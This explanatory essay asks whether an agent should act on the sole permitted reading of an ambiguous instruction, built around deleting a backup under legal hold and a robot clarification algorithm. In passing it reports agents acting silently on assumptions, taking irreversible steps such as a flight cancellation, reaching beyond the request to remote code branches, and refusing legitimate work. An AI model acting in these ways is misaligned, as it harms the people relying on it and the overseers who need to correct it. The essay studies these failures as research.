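# When an ambiguous instruction has only one permitted reading: act on it or ask first?

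## What is the situation, and what can the agent do?

Instructions often contain a phrase that could refer to more than one thing, and sometimes the rules permit only one of the readings. Suppose a system administrator tells a software agent, a program that carries out tasks on a company's computers without step-by-step supervision, to "delete the old backup". The company has two old backups, one from March and one from June. It is being sued, and its lawyers have put the March backup under a legal hold, an order to preserve material that may become evidence. Nothing the administrator has said so far indicates which backup they meant.

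Her instruction is a directive, meaning an instruction, request or command to do something. The phrase "the old backup" could refer to either the March backup or the June one, which is called referential ambiguity. A candidate is one possible referent together with the action that would follow, so the candidates here are deleting March and deleting June. *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Resolution of Referential Ambiguity* (Williams, Yazdani and colleagues, 2018) gives a physical example in which a robot and a person have just left a kitchen that has one medical kit on the table and another on the counter, and the person asks the robot to go back and grab "the medical kit".

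A candidate is permitted if no norm, rule or access right that binds the agent rules it out. It is feasible if the agent can do it in the current situation. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) proposed that a robot in this position should act and say what it assumed. The paper puts the same distinction in terms of planning. An action is permissible if carrying it out involves no action or state of the world that the robot's rules list as forbidden, and it is infeasible if something else prevents it, such as physical inability. The sole permitted candidate is the only one that passes both tests, which in the example is deleting June.

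Legal holds show why the agent needs to test both permission and feasibility. Under the US National Archives' *Holds on NARA's Operational Records and Other Related Documentary Materials* (2020), staff must not delete material under a hold even if it is otherwise due for destruction. The policy doesn't lock the files, so an agent working under a similar policy might still be able to delete March. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a hold that prevents anyone from deleting a backup while the hold is active. However, a copy of the backup in another region or account does not carry the hold, a delete request may succeed while the system is still setting the hold up, and a user with sufficient permissions can release it. An agent that tries a deletion to see whether it goes through therefore learns little about whether the deletion is permitted.

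### The possible responses

The agent has five main options.

| Response | In the backup case | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | It deletes June and reports only that the job is done. | The administrator loses no time, but if she meant March she may not notice until she needs June. |
| Act with a stated assumption | It starts deleting June and tells her that it takes her to mean June, because March is under a hold. | She can object, but perhaps too late. |
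| Ask a confirmation question | It asks whether she wants June deleted, and waits for a yes. | The work stops until she answers, and she may say yes without thinking. |
| Make an open clarification request | It asks which backup she means, and waits. | The work stops, she has to do more of the thinking, and she may pick the one the agent cannot delete. |
| Decline | It deletes nothing and explains why. | A task that the agent could have done properly stays undone. |

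A stated assumption and a confirmation question can contain almost the same words. The difference is whether the agent waits.

Researchers who test agents group these responses in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, counts only an explicit refusal or a clarification request as holding back; an agent that carries out the critical action while hedging about it has acted. The robot benchmark in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) similarly treats a robot that makes a reasonable assumption and proceeds as having acted, and one that puts a clarifying question inside an otherwise complete plan as having abstained. Both benchmarks put silent action and stated assumptions in one class. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) separate them in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study of deep research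 agents, which search the web and write long reports. They sorted the agents' behaviour into asking, assuming openly, and showing no awareness that anything was missing. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, counts announcing an assumption such as "I will assume the data is sorted" as a type of failure, because the agent has made up a constraint when it should have asked.

Few people defend silent action. It was the most common failure in the single-turn tests of *ClarEval*, where an agent would assume the most likely meaning of "clean up" and write code based on it. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) object that a silent agent leaves no record of what it didn't know or what it assumed, and gives nobody a chance to step in.

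Stating an assumption leaves a record, but it does not obviously improve the result. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and compared the resulting reports with reports on the complete questions. In three of four conditions, quality fell further when the agent had stated an assumption than when it had noticed nothing missing. They suggest that agents tend to notice the gaps that are hard to fill. If so, stating the assumption did no harm and was just more common on difficult questions. Those agents also had no rule to narrow down the possibilities, so the finding applies only weakly to the two backups.

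Timing matters too. Liu and colleagues describe agents that take an irreversible step before they see the problem. One cancelled a traveller's flight, then found that it could not make the new booking. If deleting June takes a second and nobody can undo it, the administrator will read the agent's assumption too late to stop the deletion.

Asking first also has drawbacks. In *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004) found that users of a spoken dialogue system preferred fewer confirmation turns when the dialogue contained no error, and explicit confirmation when it did. But nobody knows in advance whether a dialogue will contain an error. People can also stop reading the questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably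 concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic cites it in favour of a setting that asks less often. Still, if a user approves nearly every prompt, her approval is weak evidence about which backup she had in mind.

The wording of an open question also matters. Williams and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine telling a robot to pick up "the mug" when several mugs stood on a table. With two mugs, 70% wanted the robot to list both. With three, only 20% wanted a list, and the rest preferred "Which mug would you like?" The sample is small, and none of the mugs was off limits. Listing both backups would offer to delete March, which the agent will not do whatever the answer. A question can also be too general to help. In *ClarEval*, agents sometimes detected a problem but asked only for "more details", without saying which. Williams and colleagues also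 observe that before asking anything, an agent has to consider whether the speaker is likely to be able to answer, and whether looking around for itself would be a better use of the time.

Declining is the safest response for the data, but it can still be a mistake. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian mainly criticize agents for proceeding too readily, yet they accept that refusing legitimate requests is also a failure. Liu and colleagues built the same view into their scoring. Each of their tasks has two versions that differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, and it gets credit only for handling both correctly. An agent that always refuses therefore scores zero, as does one that always acts.

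### Neighbouring cases

Small changes to the example produce different problems. Jackson and Williams show this with a simulated robot that has five objects in front of it: a mug, a red notebook, a green notebook, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. The robot's rules forbid it to destroy anything or to fetch the fragile vase.

"Get the notebook" has two permitted readings. The same problem arises with backups if a company has no lawsuit and no legal hold, so the agent may delete either the March or the June backup. The rules don't determine which one the administrator means, so the agent has to find out from the administrator or from some other clue.

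"Destroy the notebook" has no permitted reading. The same would be true of "delete the old backup" if the lawyers had put both backups under a hold. Finding out which backup the administrator meant would then change nothing, since the agent would have to refuse either way.

"Destroy the mug" is unambiguous because there is only one mug, and the rules forbid destroying it. An administrator who writes "delete the March backup" has also given an unambiguous instruction that the rules forbid. The agent knows that she has asked for something forbidden, but it can't tell whether she knew it was forbidden.

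"Get the vase" is the case that matches the original example. The phrase fits two vases equally well, but the robot is allowed to fetch only the plastic one. The speaker normally determines which object to fetch, but here the rules appear to determine it.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

The rules help much less when a directive is unclear in other ways. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) criticize robotics papers for using these terms interchangeably, and give a household example of each. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when there are several apples. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because it doesn't specify how clean the table must be. "Pick up the toy car from under the table" leaves the robot uncertain when it cannot see the car from where it stands, and the sensible next step is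 to move and look.

Philosophers of language draw the lines more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), vague words are usually identified by their borderline cases. An ambiguous word, such as "bat", has several meanings. By that definition, "Jane's sister" is not ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, because the meaning of the words is clear and they just don't specify which sister. The same is true of "the old backup". Robotics researchers still call such cases referential ambiguity, which is harmless as long as the term means only that the phrase fits more than one thing.

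The word "old" is vague. If the company also had a backup from three weeks ago, it would be unclear whether that backup counted as old. The agent would have to settle how many candidates there were before it could claim that only one was permitted. This problem doesn't arise in the example because both backups are plainly old.

Missing information is a different problem because there may be no list of candidates to choose from. If the administrator says "schedule a backup" and gives no time, the company's rules might exclude business hours, but they are unlikely to leave only one possible time. Liu and colleagues treat missing parameters and ambiguous actions as separate categories. Real requests mix the two, as in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's example of telling a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The reference to Sarah is ambiguous, and a rule might settle it, for instance if only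 one Sarah were eligible. The amount and the reason are missing, and identifying the right Sarah doesn't supply them.

Omissions like these are common. Over two weeks, Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers who had reworded their questions after seeing an answer. In 176 pairs, the final query added information, most often the scope of the question, such as its period or place. The sample is small for estimating a general rate, but these researchers often realized what they should have specified only after seeing an answer.

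### Permitted and intended

Whether a candidate reading is permitted depends on the action and the rules, so the agent can check by looking up the hold in a register. It has no similar record of which reading the administrator intended.

She may well mean June, but she may mean March. She may not know about the hold, may believe the lawyers have lifted it, or may even want the evidence gone. The register entry is the same in all these cases. If she meant March and the agent deletes June, it breaks no rule but destroys a backup that nobody asked it to destroy.

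In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that an engineering specification can pass a rule check and still misread the brief. They had language-model agents turn 50 written briefs into specifications for software that works out where a mechanical part needs material. Thirteen automatic checks then looked for faults such as a missing load or a support that left the part free to move. The specifications that misread the brief passed these checks. For example, an agent could add a sensible-looking solid pad that the brief never mentioned, and the design problem would still be well formed. The checks concerned physics and computing resources rather than duties, and a brief usually allows many specifications, whereas the backup case allows only one reading. The study therefore doesn't show how often the only permitted reading is wrong.

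Access rights are also a poor guide, because an agent may be able to reach things that the request doesn't cover. In one incident that Anthropic has described from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a program's code, and the agent turned to the branches on the remote server. Anthropic classes this as scope escalation.

The agent needs a further premise about the administrator to get from "only June is permitted" to "she meant June". The usual premise is good faith, meaning that she knows the relevant rules and asks only for what they allow. She and the agent must also have the same two backups in mind. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that good faith is not always a safe assumption, and mention children who abuse robots. But the premise can also fail without malice, because an honest administrator who missed the lawyers' email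 doesn't know the relevant rules.

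## How does the rule of acting on the only permitted reading work?

Jackson and Williams turned the assumption of good faith into a short algorithm for a robot that takes spoken instructions. Before replying to an ambiguous instruction, the robot works out what each possible reading would involve and discards those that its rules forbid or that it can't carry out. Its reply depends on how many readings remain.

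### Finding and testing the candidates

The algorithm runs after reference resolution, the stage at which the robot's software matches phrases to things in the world. If someone says "Could you please point to the box?", the software turns this into a formula meaning that the human wants the robot to point to X, where X is a box it hasn't yet identified. If reference resolution finds two matching boxes, the candidate readings are pointing to the first box and pointing to the second. If it finds only one, the algorithm doesn't run.

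The robot then tests each candidate in a copy of its world model, which stores where things are and other facts about them. It searches for an action or sequence of actions that would produce the result the speaker asked for. The software stores each action with its preconditions, which must hold before the action can start, and its effects. For getting a vase, the precondition might be that the robot's hand is empty, and the effect that the robot is holding the vase.

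Each action has to pass two checks. The robot's rules must not forbid the action or any state it would bring about, and the action's preconditions must hold, judging by what the robot can observe and what it already knows. If the action passes both checks, the simulation assumes it succeeds.

Candidates that are both permitted and feasible go on a list of acceptable candidates, and the rest go on another list with the reason each one failed. A candidate can fail because the rules forbid the action, the plan leads to a forbidden state, the robot doesn't know how to do what the speaker wants, or something it needs is missing.

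The robot makes a new copy of the world model for each candidate. Otherwise, after the robot simulated picking up one vase, its simulated hand would still be full when it simulated picking up the other.

An agent with two old backups could do the same with its records of the company's storage, leaving both real backups intact. It would mark March as deleted in one copy of the records, see that this breaks the legal hold, and reject that candidate. It would then mark June as deleted in a fresh copy and find nothing wrong. However, the agent can only catch a hold that is in its records.

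### What the robot says and does

If no candidate is acceptable, the robot explains why it can't carry out each one, then waits for further instructions. If only one is acceptable, the robot states its assumption and adopts that candidate as a goal. If several are acceptable, the robot asks which one the speaker meant. It leaves the rejected candidates out of the question, because asking about a forbidden action can suggest that the robot is willing to do it.

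The scene with the mug, two notebooks and two vases produces all three responses. The rules list destroying as a forbidden action and getting the fragile vase as a forbidden state, so they exclude any sequence of actions in which the robot gets that vase.

When someone says "Get the vase", reference resolution returns the plastic vase and the fragile vase as equally likely. The robot tries each option in a separate copy of the world model and finds that getting the plastic vase breaks no rule, while getting the fragile vase leads to a forbidden state. Only the plastic vase is acceptable, so the robot says "I am assuming you want me to get the plastic vase" and "I cannot get the fragile vase because it requires a forbidden state." It then starts to get the plastic vase without waiting for an answer.

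The other directives turn out as follows.

| Directive | Acceptable candidates | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the mug" | Not ambiguous | The robot says "Okay" and gets the mug. |
| "Destroy the mug" | Not ambiguous | It refuses: "I cannot destroy the mug because destroy is forbidden action." |
| "Get the notebook" | Green notebook, red notebook | It asks "Do you mean that you want me to get the green notebook" or the red one, and waits. |
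| "Destroy the notebook" | None | It says "I believe that I cannot destroy the green notebook because destroy is forbidden action", says the same of the red one, and waits. |
| "Destroy the vase" | None | It gives the same explanation for the two vases, and waits. |

In the published pseudocode, a robot with one acceptable candidate states only its assumption. In the demonstration, the robot also says why it rejected the other vase, which is useful to a speaker who wanted that one. But the reason it gives, "a forbidden state", doesn't tell her much. Jackson and Williams suggest that the rule might exist because the vase is too fragile to trust the robot with, but the robot doesn't mention fragility. In the backup case, an agent could say that March is under a legal hold, which the administrator can check.

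The refusals are long-winded. Jackson and Williams consider having the robot say once that the action is forbidden, without going through the objects. That would work for destroying, which the rules always forbid, but it would be misleading when a rule covers only some objects. A robot that may not hit people may still hit a baseball, and a robot that said it couldn't get vases would be wrong about the plastic one.

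The question about the notebooks is also clumsy, but it mentions getting them. In Williams and colleagues' survey about mugs, 80% of participants preferred a question that showed the robot had understood what they wanted it to do. The algorithm fits the survey's findings less well when there are more than two acceptable candidates, because it lists them all, which most participants didn't want.

The algorithm decides how to respond based only on the number of acceptable candidates. Whether a rule forbids getting the other vase or the vase is on a shelf that the robot can't reach, the robot assumes that the speaker meant the plastic one, and only the explanation changes. The assumption is better supported when a rule forbids the other vase, because a speaker acting in good faith has a reason not to ask for a forbidden vase but may not know how high the robot can reach.

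The algorithm also ignores how likely each candidate was before the checks. Reference resolution estimates these probabilities and drops candidates below a threshold, but the algorithm doesn't compare the probabilities of the rest. If the fragile vase had a probability of 70% and the plastic vase 30%, and both cleared the threshold, the robot would still assume the speaker meant the plastic one.

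### Why earlier robots asked first

Jackson and Williams added the algorithm to DIARC (Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection), a software architecture for robots. In *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, Scheutz, Williams and colleagues describe it as a collection of components that run in parallel and send each other messages in a logical notation. Different robots can use different components.

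A spoken instruction goes through several components. A speech recognizer turns the sound into text, and a parser turns the text into a logical formula. Another component works out what the speaker is trying to do, since "Can you get the ball?" is normally a request for the ball, although it is phrased as a question about the robot's abilities. Reference resolution then identifies the ball. Finally, the goal manager receives a goal, selects actions to achieve it and supervises them.

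DIARC already had a moral check, but it was in the goal manager, which looked for forbidden actions and states only after receiving a goal. The check grew out of a system that Scheutz, Malle and Briggs designed in *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (2015). That system could detect some norm violations and keep a record from which the robot could justify its actions.

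An ambiguous directive didn't reach this check. Until the robot identified which notebook the speaker meant, it had no definite goal to pass on, and its language components could issue a clarification request immediately. If someone said "Destroy the notebook", the robot would ask whether to destroy the green one or the red one, even though it would have refused to destroy either.

Williams and colleagues explain how the earlier system decided when to ask. In one example, someone says "Can you grab the medkit that is near the book?" in a place with two medical kits and two books. The robot rates how well each pairing of a kit and a book fits the description. The first kit scores 0.4 with the first book and 0.6 with the second, and the second kit scores 1.0 with the first book. Dividing each score by the total of 2.0 gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The system then adds the first kit's two values,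 so each kit ends up with 0.5.

The system then applies its rules for interpreting requests. It treats an intention as unclear if its estimated probability is close to 0.5, or if the evidence only narrows it to a wide range. Unless the rules change the figures, the robot will ask which kit the speaker means. The calculation does not depend on whether the robot is allowed to grab either kit.

Williams and colleagues had already noticed that this could waste effort. They suggested that a robot might stop trying to identify an object if it could not or should not carry out the command whichever object the speaker meant. But that would require linking the components more closely, which would make the system more complex, prevent researchers from using one component without the other, and make each component's performance harder to assess separately.

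Jackson and Williams put a new component between reference resolution and the goal manager. This component runs the goal manager's checks on each candidate reading in a copy of the world model. If only one passes, the goal manager receives it as an ordinary goal. The goal manager also stops a sequence of actions if the robot encounters a forbidden action or state that it hadn't foreseen.

This arrangement lets researchers improve the robot's rules without rewriting the algorithm. The rules in the vase scene are just a list of banned actions and states. Jackson's doctoral dissertation, *Agency and Influence* (2022), describes adding a planner that takes norms into account and a module that recognizes the robot's surroundings, to handle rules that depend on context, such as a rule against speaking loudly in a library but not outside. Almost all the changes were in the goal manager. Work on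 DIARC continues, and *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols* (Scheutz and Krause, 2026) shows how to make its actions available as tools that AI agents can call.

### Why the robot doesn't wait for a yes

Jackson and Williams considered having the robot ask for confirmation ("Do you want me to get the plastic vase?"), explain why it couldn't get the fragile one, and wait. They decided against this because it would probably make the robot slower and more burdensome for people acting in good faith, who probably meant the plastic vase anyway.

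This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. They didn't time the two versions or measure how often people in this situation mean the permitted candidate. Their experiment involved a request to steal a cash box, where every candidate was forbidden.

They also argue that giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt can't lead the robot to accept a forbidden command, because it has already checked the candidate against its rules. This is an advantage when the speaker is malicious, since assuming she means well won't help her get the robot to break something. But the check protects only what the rules cover, and the rules don't cover the June backup.

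They also consider that a robot might fetch the plastic vase when the speaker wanted a third one that it couldn't see. They don't regard this as a serious problem, partly because the robot would have fetched the plastic vase anyway if the fragile one hadn't been there. "The vase" would then have seemed unambiguous, so the robot would have had no reason to ask.

That comparison is fair if the speaker wants the third vase, since the fragile one has nothing to do with the mistake. It doesn't help if she wants the fragile vase, because she wouldn't be asking for it if it weren't there. Seeing the fragile vase gives the robot a reason to doubt what she means that it wouldn't have if it saw only the plastic one.

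Jackson and Williams accept that it may be right to require confirmation when a wrong assumption could have extremely bad consequences. Permanently deleting a backup might qualify, but fetching the wrong vase probably wouldn't, because the robot can put it back. The algorithm has no measure of how bad a mistake would be, so a designer would have to decide in advance which actions need confirmation.

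*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sorts directives for robots that use language models. A directive counts as clear if it is feasible and permitted and has one admissible reading, and as ambiguous if it has several that lead to different actions. The operator sets a penalty for each kind of error. In the paper's main setting, the penalty is 5 for carrying out an ambiguous directive and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the directive must be one or the other, the robot acts without asking only when the probability that it is clear is above 5/6.

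### Where the method runs out

The algorithm suits phrases that could refer to only a few things. Jackson and Williams give "Take the thing to the place" as an example of a command that could have hundreds or even thousands of readings. In a building with 20 movable objects and 15 places to put them, it would have 300. Simulating them all might take too much computation, and a question that listed every acceptable one would be far too long.

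To apply the rule for a sole permitted candidate, a robot has to test every candidate or have some other way to exclude the ones it doesn't test. If it simulates only the three most likely of the 300 candidates and one passes, some of the other 297 might be permitted too.

Jackson and Williams discuss several things the robot could say instead. It could say "I do not know what you mean. Can you be more specific?" But the speaker presumably thought she had been specific enough, and she wouldn't learn from this reply what went wrong. The robot could offer two or three likely readings and ask whether she meant something else, as long as it first checked that those readings were permitted. Or it could say that it doesn't know what "the thing" and "the place" refer to, which requires no simulation. Jackson and Williams suggest using their algorithm when there are few candidates and a less precise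 question when there are many.

The algorithm doesn't yet reliably handle the opposite problem, in which nothing fits the phrase. DIARC sometimes deals with an unfamiliar description by assuming that the thing exists. In an example from Williams and colleagues, someone sends a robot to the room at the end of the hall. If the robot's world model has no such room, the robot adds a hypothetical one and carries on. That may be sensible for a room the robot can look for, but it leaves no known candidates to check against the rules.

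Jackson and Williams discussed only referential ambiguity in their 2020 preprint, but they considered other kinds of ambiguity in directives in the 2022 version. "Can you punch Shaun?" might be a question about the robot's abilities or a request to punch him. A speech recognizer might also confuse "brake" with "break". If someone tells a robot to brake a cart and the rules forbid breaking things, the rules could help the robot work out which word the person said.

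The algorithm could handle such cases without modification if the earlier components passed on all the plausible interpretations, but at present they pass on only the one they rate highest. If the speech recognizer transcribes "brake" as "break", the robot will refuse a harmless instruction because the algorithm never receives "brake" as a candidate.

The simulation is also limited because it uses causes and conditions and doesn't model physics. It assumes that an action will have its listed effects and that, for instance, the robot won't fall over. It can't predict that the fragile vase would probably break in the robot's grip, so somebody has to supply a rule against getting it. It also wouldn't predict that the robot's arm might knock over the fragile vase while reaching for the plastic one.

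Software agents face a similar problem with side effects. Suppose the company's newer backups record only what has changed since June. Deleting the June backup would make them useless, but such a simulation would not show this unless someone had listed it among the effects of the deletion. Without that entry, the agent would classify the deletion as acceptable and go ahead.

Jackson and Williams also doubt that the robot should so readily assume the person means the only permitted candidate when the rules forbid dozens of others. Programming the robot to respond differently would be fairly easy. They think deciding what it should do is harder and will require studies of how people communicate.

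## Why think the permitted reading is the intended one?

When someone says "Get the vase", the robot assumes she means the one it is allowed to fetch. Whether that is sensible depends on how people make and understand requests, which philosophers and psychologists have studied since the 1950s. They have good evidence that listeners rule out an object that plainly won't work, but much less evidence that listeners rule out a suitable object because it is off limits.

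### What a request takes for granted

The philosopher John Searle listed the conditions that a proper request meets. According to *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025), the speaker must want the hearer to do something in the future, her words must count as an attempt to get him to do it, and he must be able to do it, which Searle called a preparatory condition. Suppose someone says "put the cube in the can" when there are two cans and the cube is too big for one of them. The request meets that last condition only if she means the other can, so the hearer has a reason to ignore the small one.

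Permission isn't on the list. People sometimes use "able" to cover it, as when a lawyer says she can't discuss a client, but a request for something forbidden is still a request. Sadock's handbook chapter *Speech Acts* explains that J. L. Austin, whose work Searle built on, distinguished two ways for an utterance to go wrong. In the first, the act doesn't happen at all, as when a random stranger recites the marriage ceremony over a couple and nobody gets married. In the second, the act is flawed but still happens, as when someone makes an insincere promise. "Destroy the mug", said to the robot, is more like the insincere promise. Something is wrong with it, but what the speaker wants is perfectly clear.

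The word "the" gives the hearer another clue. A speaker who says "the vase" normally expects the hearer to be able to tell which vase she means. If there are two in front of them, he can look for something that makes one stand out to her. They might both know that the fragile vase is off limits, which leaves the plastic one. But she might also have been admiring the fragile vase a minute ago, or might not have noticed the plastic one. The word suggests that she has a particular vase in mind without indicating which.

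The philosopher Paul Grice argued that hearers work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. According to *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation*, we assume that a speaker is following the norms of conversation, such as being truthful, informative and relevant, unless we have reason to think otherwise. On this account, the default should help people resolve ambiguity.

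However, those norms concern how people talk, and a speaker can follow all of them while asking for something forbidden. A burglar who tells her accomplice to grab "the cash box" may be truthful, brief and relevant. Grice's kind of cooperation helps the accomplice understand her, but it doesn't make her less likely to want someone else's cash box, so it can't replace good faith.

### Listeners set aside what won't work

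Psychologists have tested the part of the argument about ability. In *Circumscribing Referential Domains during Real-Time Language Comprehension*, Chambers, Tanenhaus and colleagues (2002) recorded where people looked while they followed spoken instructions to move objects around a table. People tend to look at an object as they work out that the speaker means it, so their eye movements show which objects they are considering.

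The first experiment, with 12 people, tested the effect of a single word. When people heard "put it inside the can" and the can was the only container among the possible destinations, they started looking at it around the end of the word "inside", before hearing "can". When there were three containers, they waited for the noun. They also waited when told to put the object "below the can", since an object can go below anything.

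The second experiment is closer to the vase problem. Sixteen people saw a large can and a small can among other objects, and heard an instruction such as "Pick up the cube. Now put it inside the can." Sometimes the cube fitted in both cans, and sometimes only in the large one. The researchers measured the time from the start of the word "can" to the start of the person's final eye movement to the can they used.

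| Situation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Two cans, and the object fits both | 542 milliseconds |
| Two cans, and the object fits one | 453 milliseconds |
| Only one can on the table | 412 milliseconds |

People were reliably faster when the cube fitted only one can. The difference between that case and having only one can on the table was not statistically reliable. This comparison is a little rough because the one-can figure comes from trials included for another purpose. Even so, a can that was too small seems to have caused little confusion, although it was in plain view and the word "can" described it.

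Chambers and colleagues checked whether people might just have been looking for anywhere the cube would go, paying little attention to the wording, by changing "the can" to "a can" in half the instructions. With "a can", people took 500 to 600 milliseconds to show a clear preference for one can when only one was suitable, compared with 200 to 300 when both were. If they had only been looking for a place to put the cube, having one suitable can should have helped them as much as it did with "the can". "A can" suggests that there are several to choose from, so people seem to have found it odd when there was only one option. They were combining what was possible with what the words led them to expect.

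Using the small can was also technically possible. Someone could have wedged a corner of the large cube into its mouth and claimed to have followed the instruction. The listeners ruled out a can that would do the job badly, which takes more judgement than checking whether an action is possible.

*Actions and Affordances in Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (Chambers, Tanenhaus and Magnuson, 2004) found that the same kind of narrowing affects how people understand the grammar of a sentence. Listeners heard instructions such as "Pour the egg in the bowl over the flour", with two eggs on the table. If both eggs were liquid, listeners took "in the bowl" to specify which egg. If only one was liquid, they tended at first to take it as the place to pour the egg. Only one egg could be poured, so "the egg" was already clear enough, and they assumed that "in the bowl" meant something else.

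When more than one object fits an instruction, people keep considering all of them. Kako and Trueswell (2000), in *Verb Meanings, Object Affordances, and the Incremental Restriction of Reference*, gave 16 students instructions such as "Now I want you to fold the towel." Before the noun could affect their eye movements, students spent 17% of the time looking at the towel if it was the only thing they could fold. If there was also a napkin, they spent 7% on the towel and 9% on the napkin. With "pick up", which applied to everything on the table, they looked at the towel only 4% or 5% of the time. This matches how the robot treated the two notebooks.

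Chambers and colleagues connect their results with Searle's condition. An instruction presupposes that the hearer can carry it out, so he can start planning the action and ignore objects that wouldn't work. A question about whether something is possible doesn't presuppose this. In a preliminary test, they asked people "Can you put the cube inside the can?", and the pattern of response times suggested that people didn't immediately rule out the small can. The researchers couldn't compare this properly with the main experiment because people often answered before moving their eyes.

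"Delete the old backup" presupposes that there is an old backup the agent can delete. "Can we delete the old backup?" may be a polite way to say the same thing, but the administrator may be asking because she has heard about a legal hold. In that case she could well mean the March backup, and the agent should tell her about the hold without deleting anything.

### Does the same hold for permission?

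No comparable experiment seems to have tested a case in which both objects would work but a rule forbids using one of them. Researchers could easily design one by using two cans that both fit the cube, putting a "do not use" label on one, and varying whether the speaker can see the label. If people reason about what the speaker would ask for, the label should help them only when she can see it, but if they look for the label more readily than they think about her, it should help them either way.

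The closest study is probably *Pragmatic effects on reference resolution in a collaborative task* (Hanna and Tanenhaus, 2004). In it, 12 people helped a cook, who was working for the researchers, follow a recipe. The helper could reach everything on the table, but the cook couldn't reach the helper's side. In some trials, each side had a packet of cake mix, and the cook asked the helper to put "the cake mix" next to the mixing bowl. Helpers took her to mean the packet on their own side when her hands were empty, but considered both packets when her hands were full.

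The helper could have moved either packet in both situations, so his own abilities don't explain the result. He seems to have considered why the cook would ask. When her hands were free, she could move the nearer packet herself and needed help only with the other one. The researchers had also told the helpers to move things from their own side, and from the cook's side when she was in the middle of something, and both people knew this rule. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people use shared rules to work out what a speaker means, though it can't separate the rule's effect from that of the cook's obvious needs.

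In a presentation on the study, Faust (2014) raises two further doubts. The cook's wording differed between the situations, which might have given the helper a hint: she said "Oh, first could you" when her hands were full. She wore sunglasses to hide where she was looking, but she might have given other signals.

Psychologists also disagree about how readily hearers take the speaker's point of view. Keysar and colleagues argued that hearers start from their own view of the scene and use what they share with the speaker later, to correct mistakes. Hanna and Tanenhaus objected that Keysar's experiments had made people ignore very noticeable objects that the speaker couldn't see. *All P's or mixed vegetables?* supports Hanna and Tanenhaus, concluding that in natural tasks listeners quickly take account of possible actions and of the speaker's knowledge and apparent intentions. A software agent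 doesn't need to match the speed of human listeners. But if Keysar is right, people often overlook the other person's point of view at first, and an administrator may do the same when she gives an instruction. She might know about only one old backup and not consider that the agent can see two.

A study of Chinese pronouns, *Who is respectful?* (Jiang and Zhou, 2015), involves a more clearly social norm. Participants read about a speaker and two other characters, then read a remark containing *nin*, a respectful word for "you". When the two characters differ in status, readers can use *nin* to work out whom the speaker is addressing. However, this norm is about which word to use, so a speaker who follows it reveals whom she means. By contrast, a speaker can say "the vase" just as easily whether she wants the fragile one or the plastic one.

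Feasibility and permission also differ in what the speaker is likely to know and want. In the experiments with cans, everyone could see the size of the cube, and nobody had anything to gain from asking for the impossible. With a legal hold, the speaker may not know about it or may have something to gain from a request that violates it. But physical limits aren't always the better guide to what the speaker meant. An administrator who knows about the hold may not know that the agent lacks access to the server where one of the backups is stored. How well either kind of obstacle indicates her meaning depends on whether she knows about it and would take it into account.

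The experiments show how people understand instructions, and an agent that reads instructions the same way will at least behave as speakers expect. But none of them measured how often listeners are right about what a speaker wants, since the speakers were following scripts and had no wishes of their own. So we can't use them to estimate how often someone who asks for "the old backup" wants the one that is on hold.

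### How the number of forbidden candidates matters

A simple model shows what that frequency would depend on. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose there are n old backups, only one of which the agent may delete, and speakers are equally likely to want any one of them deleted. A share g of speakers act in good faith, so if they want a forbidden backup deleted, they say nothing. The others ask for whatever they want. Everyone who asks says "delete the old backup".

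If 100 administrators have two backups each and g is 0.8, the fifty who want June deleted all send the instruction. Of the fifty who want March deleted, forty keep quiet and ten send it anyway. The agents receive 60 instructions, and 50 of them (83%) are about June.

Now suppose each administrator has 20 backups and 19 are on hold. Only five of the 100 administrators want the permitted backup deleted. Of the other 95, 76 say nothing and 19 give the instruction anyway. The agents receive 24 instructions, and only five (21%) are about the permitted backup. The administrators are as honest and well informed as before, but most of the backups they might want deleted are now on hold.

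In general, the probability that the speaker means the permitted candidate is

1 / (1 + (1 − g)(n − 1)).

| Share acting in good faith (g) | 2 candidates | 5 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 56% | 21% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 83% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 96% | 84% |

This supports Jackson and Williams's doubts about assuming the permitted reading is intended when the rules forbid dozens of others. If 80% of speakers act in good faith, the permitted reading is at most 50% likely to be the intended one when there are six or more candidates. For the agent to be 90% sure, about 89% of speakers would have to act in good faith with two candidates, and more than 99% with 20. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause.

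But a longer list of forbidden candidates doesn't always raise their combined probability, which is what matters. The model assumes that speakers are equally likely to want each one, and that is often false. Suppose 18 of the 19 held backups are small test files that nobody has thought about for years. If the administrator almost certainly means either March or June, the test files hardly matter, and the probability is close to 83% again.

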